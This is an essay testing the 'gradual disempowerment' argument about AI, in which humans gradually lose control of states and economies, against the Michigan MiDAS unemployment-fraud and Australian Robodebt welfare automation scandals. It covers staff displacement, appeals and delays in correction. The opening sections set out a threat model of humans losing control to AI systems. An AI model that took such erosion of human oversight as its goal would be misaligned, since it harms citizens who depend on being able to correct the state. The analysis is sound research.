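# Welfare automation scandals as precedents for gradual disempowerment by AI

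## The gradual disempowerment argument and what a precedent would have to show

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over large social systems, such as states, economies and cultures, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps rather than in a sudden takeover. Most writing on the subject concerns the future, but welfare agencies have already begun replacing staff with software. In several countries, the software cut off benefits or claimed debts from people who had done nothing wrong. These cases are rare evidence of what happens when a government removes its officials from decisions about citizens.

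The basic situation is much the same from country to country. A woman gets a letter from the welfare agency demanding several thousand dollars, and the figure is wrong. She rings the agency, but the person who answers can see the figure and not change it. She asks for a review, and the reviewer sends her case back through the same software. In *We've seen this before* (2026), an opinion piece in The New Daily, an Australian lawyer recalls clients who did not understand their debt notices. The New Daily (2026) has also carried a complaint that, under a newer Australian system, reviewers can only order another assessment by the same system, even at the national administrative tribunal.

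The woman with the letter may be an early victim of the gradual loss of human control that worries AI researchers. Or this may be a familiar kind of political story with newer technology, in which politicians wanted money back from welfare claimants, used computers to get it, and then lost in the courts and in parliament. To choose between these readings, we need a fairly exact idea of what the gradual disempowerment argument claims.

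### The argument in six claims

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the gradual disempowerment argument. It first circulated in January 2025 and appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026 the argument had reached general news with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Better-known accounts of AI risk involve a machine that deceives its makers or seizes power, but this one does not require such a machine. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a newsletter commentary on the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the AI systems need not be misaligned (that is, pursue goals their makers never intended), disobey, revolt or collude. People in general could lose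 their influence even if each system did exactly as its owner asked.

The reasoning runs as follows.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and economies, and these systems at present produce results that broadly suit people. Nothing makes this automatic.
2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate human actions, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
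3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can use its wealth to shape regulation, for instance, and the regulation can then make it wealthier.
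6. If many systems drift far enough, and together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. The authors regard that as an existential catastrophe.

The argument rests mostly on a distinction between two kinds of control. Explicit control is influence that people exercise on purpose, by voting, suing, appealing or protesting. Implicit control is influence that people have because a system needs their work, taxes or cooperation to function. A government that treats nurses badly enough will run short of nurses, even if no nurse votes against it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Implicit control is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has yet lived without it.

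"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that explicit control through elections and courts would not be enough to protect people once the need for human work had gone. Those in power honour election results and court orders partly because they cannot run the country without the people who would object if they didn't. If they no longer depended on those people, elections would continue, but those in power would have less reason to respect the results. Welfare automation can help test this claim because it removes human workers from one part of the state while leaving elections and courts in place.

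### What states need people for

Taxes are the simplest example. A government that lives on income tax has reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lived on taxes from AI profits to oil-funded states, whose rulers can neglect much of the population without losing revenue. Such a state would have little incentive to offer its citizens representation. Mowshowitz, who agrees with nearly everything else in the paper, doubts that this link matters much, and alludes to Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who pay no income tax. These people still vote. Mowshowitz puts more weight on the ability of ordinary people to strike, rebel or simply not turn up for work. His doubt is relevant to welfare because many claimants already pay the state little and depend on it heavily, which puts them about as close as anyone today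 to the position that the argument predicts for everybody.

A ruler also has to allow for the possibility that soldiers and police officers will refuse an order. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud suggests that the hard part of a coup today may be convincing commanders and soldiers to go along with it, and that an automated army would remove that difficulty. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that law depends on people too. As long as people write, interpret and apply it, other people can understand what it requires and argue back, but this becomes harder as AI takes over more of the work.

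Officials can also check the state's power. A clerk or caseworker who uses judgment can notice that a rule makes no sense for the person in front of her and do something about it. Nobody designed this discretion as a constitutional safeguard, but it works like a soldier's ability to refuse to fire, because in both cases the state has to rely on a person before it can do something to a citizen.

Competition creates the pressure to remove such people. Firms, agencies and governments that keep humans in slow or expensive positions fall behind those that don't, so a decision-maker who would rather keep them may have to remove them or give up the job. Duvenaud says that once machines are plainly better at something important, putting a human in charge of it will look irresponsible, like letting a child perform surgery.

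Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI systems, or with the institutions that run on them, but their lives may stay comfortable or even improve. In the interview, Duvenaud describes a long period like this, with people living in luxury apartments while a machine economy grows around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, possibly including food and shelter. Duvenaud expects that danger later, once land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. Welfare scandals fit neither description well, because a family that loses its benefits suffers an absolute loss while most voters lose nothing they would notice.

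*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the loss of human influence would be effectively irreversible, partly because people need influence to win influence back. They might try to use the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers would by then have more money to lobby it. AI could also give governments much more power over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise. Seeing the problem may not be enough to stop it; Duvenaud compares it to a world war that everyone can see coming and nobody manages to prevent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a mechanism specific to institutions. An institution comes to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and removes it. The people who used to deliberate lose the skill, and then nobody is competent to contest what the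 system does. These are forecasts, and Duvenaud concedes that any particular scenario this far ahead sounds a bit far-fetched, but researchers can look for the loss of skill in agencies that exist now.

### What this predicts for public administration

The argument predicts that the ordinary institutions of government will stay in place but lose their influence. Elections go on, parliament sits, agencies publish their appeal procedures, and a claimant who objects to a decision still receives a form to fill in. But the claimant gets only formal review, which exists on paper but cannot change the decision, or changes that one decision and leaves the system as it was.

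*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese imperial history to describe a similar decline. Emperors kept the right to decide everything, but they could not read every report from a large empire, so power moved to whoever handled the documents. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers gained the authority to decide which reports reached the emperor. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to process information and govern. Niu argues that AI tools that retrieve, rank and summarise records now have the eunuchs' role, and that people approve a finished draft when doing so takes much less effort than reconstructing the facts behind it. In welfare, the equivalent would be a tribunal that keeps every legal power to overturn a debt but sees only the amount, not the calculation.

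Any claim that software has taken something away from administration needs an account of how administration worked before. The standard account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public directly. Lipsky argues that policy is made "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". Legislators and senior officials set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but what citizens receive depends on many small decisions by front-line staff, and those decisions added together are the agency's policy.

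They can do this because they have discretion, the freedom to judge how a rule applies to the person in front of them. Lipsky found that detailed rules often increased discretion, because the regulations of most welfare departments were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only enforce them selectively. He argues that discretion also persists because some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, while others require officials to respond to the client as a human being, since the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Another reason is that discretion encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which Lipsky thinks helps to make the welfare state legitimate in their eyes.

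He also observed that front-line workers do not always want what their managers want. They may regard a policy as illegitimate, and they can resist it in ways such as working slowly or quietly ignoring an instruction. This resistance is a nuisance for managers, but in the disempowerment argument it is a small example of implicit control, because the agency cannot carry out a policy unless its staff cooperate.

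Discretion is not good in itself. Lipsky describes overworked officials who process people in batches and, at worst, fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Together, the routines they adopt to cope can change a policy's direction and undermine the even-handed treatment that citizens expect. A claimant who met a prejudiced caseworker in 1980 might well have preferred to have a computer decide. Still, Lipsky did not think society was prepared to hand "decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats". The welfare cases help show whether that was a safe prediction.

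### The rival reading

On the other reading, AI played little part in these scandals. Elected governments decided to spend less on welfare or to pursue fraud harder, and they accepted, or chose not to examine, the risk of harming innocent people. Software made this cheaper, but so did form letters and debt collectors, and nobody bases a theory of civilisational decline on those. Talk of systems slipping out of human control may even do harm by giving ministers an excuse.

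There is good evidence that the Australian government had not lost control of Robodebt, a scheme that raised automated debts against welfare recipients, because it could have stopped the scheme sooner. Robodebt had a savings goal of $4.77 billion, according to Moynihan's *Robodebt*. Whiteford (2021) points to evidence that the government ignored signs of unlawfulness as early as 2017. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reports that the government had legal advice in March 2019 that the scheme was probably unlawful but stopped it only in November, eight months later.

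After a federal court ruled against Robodebt, the Australian government ended it and agreed to a $1.8 billion settlement, Moynihan writes. In the Netherlands, the entire government resigned in early 2021 over false fraud accusations against parents who had claimed childcare benefit, though the title of OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* raises doubts about how much such victories achieve. Explicit control appears to have worked in both countries on behalf of people with very little economic leverage, but late and after great harm to the victims. This fits the broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out how societies absorb technology and push back against it.

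### Four tests

A welfare scandal can show that removing officials from decisions took away a real check on the state, and that appeals, courts and elections were too weak or too slow to replace it. It could not confirm the whole argument, which is about permanent loss across many systems at once. Most of the software in these cases was also much simpler than current AI, and much of the pressure to automate came from a wish to save money, whereas in the argument it comes from competition. Four tests help to establish whether a case involved the loss of a real check that nothing adequately replaced.

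The test of displacement is whether software took over work in which officials had used judgment. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argued that in some large agencies the street-level official had already vanished, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key actors. A welfare agency that went through this change supports the disempowerment reading if its staff had previously weighed evidence or listened to explanations, but not if the software replaced a clerk who did arithmetic. Lipsky himself accepted that some public jobs, such as handling gun permits, involve little discretion. Automation also may not always remove judgment. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) studied 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had. But it was associated with both a more accommodating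 and a more legalistic style of enforcement, and the change in felt discretion explained neither. Because those inspectors still had their jobs, the result is more relevant to software that assists officials than to software that replaces them.

Recourse is a practical way to have a wrong decision corrected by someone with the power and the information to do so. An appeals officer with full legal authority may not know how the software reached its figure, while a call-centre worker who sees the mistake at once may have no authority to correct it. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, at Delft University of Technology, use the term "digital cages" for cases in which the design of information systems shuts people out of what the administration owes them. The test is whether human assessors had an override, the power to replace the software's result with their own. If no one in the agency had it, or if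 those who had it could not find out what had gone wrong, the case supports the disempowerment reading. If staff could have corrected the error but managers ordered them not to, the rival reading explains the case better. The distinction can blur, since somebody also had to order software without an override. It then matters whether they understood that this would remove the assessors' power to correct errors.

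A third test, direction, is whether the results match what those in charge wanted. If a minister wants to recover genuine overpayments but the software generates false ones, and nobody at the top can tell the difference, then even the people nominally in charge have lost some control of the system, much as the argument predicts. If the minister wants savings and gets them, the result is a policy that voters can punish. Intentions are hard to prove, and a minister may prefer not to know whether the overpayments are real, so the useful evidence is usually who received which warning and when.

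A minister may get exactly what he wants because the officials who would once have resisted are gone. Claimants have then lost a protection, and the minister has gained by it. Kulveit and colleagues would have reason to count this as disempowerment, since implicit control over the state has shrunk. But power has passed from some people to others, so the case is a weaker precedent for humans in general losing control. It resembles a possibility Duvenaud raises in the 80,000 Hours interview, in which governments have AI systems that do whatever they say while everyone else has to make do with restricted versions.

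Finally, correction covers what stopped the system, how long that took, and whether it stayed stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a strict standard for permanent disempowerment, under which people must lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control does not qualify. By that standard, a system that a court has shut down cannot be an example of permanent disempowerment, but it could still be an example of the process that leads there. Cases can therefore be compared by their degree of reversal: a halt, in which the system stops; repair, in which its victims receive compensation; and lasting reform, in which rules prevent its return. A case that reached lasting reform within a year or two, through ordinary appeals, would count heavily for the rival reading. A case that took many years, depended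 on a lucky lawsuit or a persistent journalist, and ended in a halt while the same government built a similar system elsewhere would look more like a society losing control.

The evidence on correction has a bias that is hard to remove, because the well-known cases are the ones someone exposed, and exposure is most of what it takes to stop a system. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that states with more administrative capacity and more digital services had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu's explanation is that capable administrations absorb errors internally before the public sees them. They may also just make fewer errors, and Niu presents the comparison only as a plausibility check. But welfare systems whose mistakes never became a scandal, if any exist, would be better examples of disempowerment than the famous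 ones, and a list of scandals would not include them.

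## Michigan: unemployment fraud decided by computer

Michigan's unemployment scandal offers unusually direct evidence on displacement because the state later reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings and counted those its software had made alone separately from those involving staff. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had switched on the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013.

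The agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, and it was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), and auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Rick Snyder, a Republican who won the governorship that year, wanted to run government like a business. The Michigan Chamber of Commerce told legislators that about $143 million had gone in 2009 to people who fraudulently claimed benefits while working. The legislature's own nonpartisan analysts estimated fraud at $25.9 million (Metro Times, 2015, *Criminalizing the unemployed*), but Snyder approved the purchase.

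### How silence became fraud

MiDAS compared claimants' records with what their employers reported and flagged any discrepancy. The agency's own calculations created some of these discrepancies. Benefits depend on weekly earnings, but many employers reported pay by the quarter, so the software divided the quarter's pay by 13 and assigned an equal share to each week. Robodebt in Australia later relied on similar averaging. Bridge Magazine reported in February 2017 on Kevin Grifka, an electrician who earned $9,407.13 early in 2014, lost his job in February and earned nothing for the rest of the quarter. The software assigned him about $724 a week, including weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits. The state demanded nearly $13,000 from him. Grifka took his pay stubs and layoff notice to the agency's Lansing office three times and spoke to three different people, but the visits didn't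 resolve the problem.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gave the fullest account of what happened after MiDAS flagged a claim in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*, a December 2020 opinion in a suit that five claimants brought against officials and contractors. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If they didn't answer, the software recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for claimants, told Bridge Magazine that one form asked people why they had thought they could claim, and that ticking "I needed the money" was enough for a finding of fraud.

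Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS could not assess. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on if-then rules, known as logic trees, that the agency had written.

After a fraud finding, the agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice that listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014. The agency charged her $362 for each week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole said she never saw a questionnaire. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case is poor evidence of a false accusation, but the identical weekly wages look very much like the result of averaging.

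Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS automatically sent a demand for payment, then had the state and federal tax authorities hand over the claimant's refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages. Because the software searched records as far back as 2007, many notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking years before. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, told Bridge Magazine that he learned of his debt in March 2015, when money went missing from his pay. He looked online and found that he owed $84,000.

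### How often the findings were wrong

Most accounts repeat an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure comes from a 2016 state review, reported by the Associated Press (2017), of 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without staff. Some writers stretch it to cover all findings. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, applies it to more than 60,000, many of which an investigator had handled.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of a larger review, finished in August 2017, of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The software alone had decided 40,195 of them, nearly two-thirds, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those. The software had started the other 22,589 cases before an investigator took them up, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of these.

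| Review | Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (full) | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (full) | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. In most reversals, the agency concluded that the person had received benefits in error but had not intended to commit fraud. That removed the penalty, which made up about four-fifths of a bill like Cole's.

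The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures on why determinations were reversed in cases where staff had been involved. The use of averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of these reversals. The U.S. Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency dropped these cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may therefore have been working after all. In another 15 per cent, the agency had reached the claimant and asked for more information, which is roughly what a caseworker would have done before making the determination.

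### What became of the staff

Michigan's unemployment agency cut a third of its workforce a year before it launched MiDAS, and Bridge Magazine wrote that the computer system had in essence replaced human beings. Many of these people would probably have lost their jobs without MiDAS, although its main contract did list eliminating manual, labour-intensive work among its goals. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Michigan Public, 2012) reported that the agency planned to end the jobs of 177 temporary workers in August 2012 and 255 permanent ones that October. The state's explanation, according to *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (CNNMoney, 2012), was that the economy had recovered and that federal money for administration had fallen with the number of claims. About half the states faced the same budget pressure. The job losses still mattered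 to claimants who needed to reach somebody. *Jobless Feel Pain as Michigan Cuts Unemployment Workers* (Cournoyer) reported that the agency answered fewer than one in ten of over a million calls in a single month as it prepared further layoffs.

Better evidence of displacement comes from the advice of CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm the state had hired for the project. CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered it too punitive. Lipsky observed this kind of quiet resistance in front-line workers, and CSG treated it as a problem to fix. It proposed that the software suggest a decision, an examiner review it, and a manager approve any departure from the suggestion. The agency went further and let the software decide. It also replaced its old questionnaire, which had warned people that failing to respond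 would count as fraud, with one that omitted this warning.

Despite staff reluctance, fraud findings rose from 2,822 in 2009 to 10,535 in 2012, before MiDAS existed, according to Bridge Magazine figures drawn from federal data. They dipped in 2013, then jumped to 23,385 in 2014. The software greatly enlarged a campaign against fraud that was already well under way.

Staff who worked on MiDAS cases had little room for judgment because they had to apply the same logic trees as the software. An examiner who got no reply to a questionnaire had to find fraud. The district court therefore thought it made little difference whether an employee or the software had made a particular finding. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in the file of Michelle Davison, another of the five. Davison said she had moved before her questionnaire went out. She gave the agency her new address that December,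 but nobody sent the form again. She won a late appeal in 2017.

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent is an unreliable measure of what human judgment adds, because investigators may have received a different kind of case, and many were following rules that produced false findings whoever applied them. I put more weight on the 44 per cent itself, since it means that errors were still very common when the person involved could not depart from the rules.

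After August 2015, only trained staff could make fraud findings. There is little evidence on how well they did. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges, who hear appeals, reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency decisions they reviewed. That figure covers every kind of dispute, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but it doesn't suggest that returning the work to staff solved the problem.

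### Who could correct a finding

While the automated process ran, claimants could reach almost nobody at the agency who could undo its results. After 45 minutes on hold and three transfers, Doss heard again that he owed $84,000. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop a collection, according to a 2021 opinion in the Cahoo case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If callers asked her staff about the finding itself, the staff told them to hang up and call another number. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

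Administrative law judges could overturn the software's findings. In June 2015, a Metro Times reporter watched one dismiss the case against an IT worker after her lawyer showed that the software had assigned her wages for weeks before she started the job. But the backlog of appeals had passed 26,000 that April, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and many people learned of the finding against them only after the 30 days to appeal had run out. Even a prompt appeal did not always stop the agency from seizing money. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a bill of $19,910, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency cleared him that September and returned the money.

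The evidence is mixed on whether officials directed what the system did. Kohl reports that the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, so the state made a lot of money from the false findings. Ng (2025), in *Robogovt*, attributes the scandal to deliberate choices by politicians and public servants, and the rules the agency wrote for MiDAS support this. Yet Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, testified that she had known of no real problems with the system. If that is true, the head of the agency did not know that most of the system's automated findings were wrong.

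### From halt to payment

Lawyers for claimants filed a federal suit in April 2015, and local journalists spent much of that year reporting on false accusations. In August, 22 months after the launch, Moffett-Massey had the automated fraud decisions switched off. She testified that her own staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. An employee of the software vendor, whom Kohl quotes, credited the newspapers. Both may be right, and if staff warnings did help, the people still working at the agency had kept some influence over it.

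The U.S. Department of Labor warned the agency in September 2015 that software could not lawfully make fraud findings. Moffett-Massey disputed this, and the department formally found a violation in November.

Collections continued after the halt. In January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to suspend them, and the two sides settled at the start of February. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to make reasonable attempts to contact claimants, to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to hold off collecting while an appeal was pending. The day after the settlement, it took another $196.36 from Doss's pay. By August 2017, two years after the halt, the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

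Refunds did not make up for losing a home or going bankrupt in the meantime. Bauserman and others had sued for damages in state court in 2015, and the courts spent years deciding whether they could sue at all. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that they had filed too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived most of the case in 2019, but held that claimants had to act within six months of first losing property. On July 26, 2022, the court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create that right, while the third would have kept an older legal test and denied damages under it.

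The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024, and payments were due within weeks, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The approval came almost eight and a half years after the halt and more than ten after the launch. About 3,200 of the roughly 50,000 people who had received fraud findings shared the money, Bridge Michigan reported. The six-month limit probably excluded many others. Claimants who sued officials personally fared worse. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a federal appeals court held in June 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like these were unconstitutional.

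Michigan put some reforms into law, banning fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer and cutting the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 per cent. But Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the appeal deadline. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes another class action, which concerned workers who had repaid pandemic benefits before the agency resolved their appeals. The agency had promised in the 2017 agreement to delay collection in fraud cases, and a few years later it was settling a very similar complaint.

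Voters had little to do with the halt, which came under the same governor who had introduced the system. Their elected representatives played a larger part. Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman, requested the review that produced the 93 per cent figure, and state legislators changed the law and set aside the settlement money. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) expects people to hold government algorithms to account mostly through lawsuits under existing law. Michigan largely fits that forecast, though Engstrom warns against relying on MiDAS as a standard example of the worst case. The clearest electoral effect came in June 2019, when Snyder's Democratic successor, Gretchen Whitmer, put Steve Gray, a lawyer who had helped to expose the scandal, in charge of the agency. But the agency continued to argue in court under Whitmer that the victims had no right to damages, until it lost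 in 2022.

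## Robodebt in Australia: automated debts and appeals that did not stop them

Australia's federal government used income averaging on a much larger scale than Michigan did, even though Australian welfare recipients could appeal to an independent tribunal with the power to overturn debts. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme, known as Robodebt, raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Terry Carney, a law professor, sat part-time on that tribunal and its predecessors for nearly 40 years. In March 2017 he ruled that the averaging method was unlawful. The government complied with his ruling in that case but kept using the method for another two years and eight months.

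A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), revealed much of what happened inside the government. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of the scheme.

### How averaging created a debt

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the payments agency in the Department of Human Services. The tax office instead recorded the total each employer had paid a person, often with no dates more exact than the tax year.

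The software compared the two records. If they didn't match, the department sent the recipient a letter telling her to go online and explain. If she didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which this averaged income was high enough to reduce her benefit. The department then demanded the money and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

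Suppose a single woman earned A$26,000 between July and December 2012, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June 2013. She correctly reported no income for those six months. Her benefit was just under A$500 a fortnight, or about A$6,400 in total. Her employer told the tax office that it had paid her A$26,000 that year, but not that she had left in December. The software therefore divided A$26,000 by 26 and counted A$1,000 as her income in every fortnight of the year.

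| | July–December 2012 | January–June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | None | Just under A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None | Just under A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None | None |

Under the income test of the time, a recipient could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. She then lost 50 cents for each dollar between A$62 and A$250, and 60 cents for each dollar above A$250. On an income of A$1,000, the reduction is

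0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = A$544.

That is more than the whole benefit, so under averaging she qualified for no benefit, and the department would have claimed back the full A$6,400, plus a penalty of up to A$640, although she owed nothing. If she had earned half as much, A$13,000, her averaged income would have been A$500 a fortnight and the reduction A$244, which would still have produced a false debt of about A$3,200.

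The woman in this example would have avoided the debt if her employer had given the correct dates, because the software would then have averaged her pay over July to December only. But accurate dates didn't protect people whose hours went up and down. Carney points out in a lecture, *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026), that the department's data showed fewer than one in ten recipients had a stable income.

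The method also reversed the burden of proof. LSJ's *Bringing robo debts before the law* cites a 1984 Federal Court decision that Centrelink must prove any debt it raises. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had gone out of business.

### A year's work every week

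Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff selected about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't resolve the mismatch, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Staff sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that the average was about right.

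Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, reports that just 7 per cent of mismatches had previously led to a debt. Staff had not investigated most of the others. The department later counted 866,857 mismatches over three tax years, and its staff opened 20,000 files a year, or about 7 per cent of the total. The designers of Robodebt reasoned that the unopened files must contain a great deal of money. Holmes thought it more likely that staff had already recovered most of what was owed, because they had chosen the most promising cases.

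The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. It later extended the scheme to more tax years, which may explain the higher target of A$4.77 billion that Moynihan gives. Savings on this scale depended on keeping staff out of the process. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, and managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

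In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it had good reason to expect that it would decide most cases by averaging. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Robodebt meets the test of displacement more clearly than Michigan's system, because software took over work in which officials had weighed evidence and spoken to people. But the department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff also used the tax office's figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. As in Michigan, people following the same rule would have made many of the same mistakes, though they could not have made 20,000 a week.

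*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director, Tenille Collins, expressed reservations about the scheme in 2014, while it was still a proposal. Other staff told the inquiry that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, but they did not restore the checks that had existed before automation.

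### Rulings that changed one case at a time

On paper, recipients who disputed a debt had good recourse through the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Tribunal members considered all the evidence and made the official's decision again, whereas a court usually decides only whether the official acted lawfully and, if not, returns the case to the agency. The tribunal's decision bound the department, and welfare appeals were free.

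Many people never got as far as an appeal. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and Holmes found it virtually impossible to work out from the department's documents what had happened. Appealing also took confidence, which a person already struggling with debt collectors might not have.

People who appealed often won. Carney ruled against Robodebt five times in 2017. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because it rested on averaging. Members accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but without considering the law that might have made it unlawful. But the 431 rulings amount to only about one for every 1,800 debts.

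The department could have appealed these rulings to the tribunal's second tier. Carney told the Royal Commission, in evidence reported in The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), that the department had commonly "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy. But it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unenforceable. It complied with each order by finding better evidence of that claimant's income, but continued to average everyone else's, so review was only formal even though claimants kept winning.

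Secrecy helped the scheme continue despite successful appeals. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so a recipient could not find out that a tribunal member had already cancelled a debt like hers. An appeal to the second tier would have made the argument over such debts public. Holmes found that, without one, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, avoided "the adverse publicity which would certainly have followed".

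The head of Social Services had a statutory duty to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Human Services had agreed to refer to Social Services any ruling that raised a significant point of law, and the two departments had agreed to consider appealing when the law needed clarification. Holmes concluded that the rulings against averaging met these criteria.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) offers a more ordinary explanation. Ms Bundy, a manager of the appeals branch, told the inquiry that she had not read the ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. According to the Goulburn Post, she accepted that the department should have appealed if it disagreed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes Holmes's finding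 that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or alerting senior staff to important ones.

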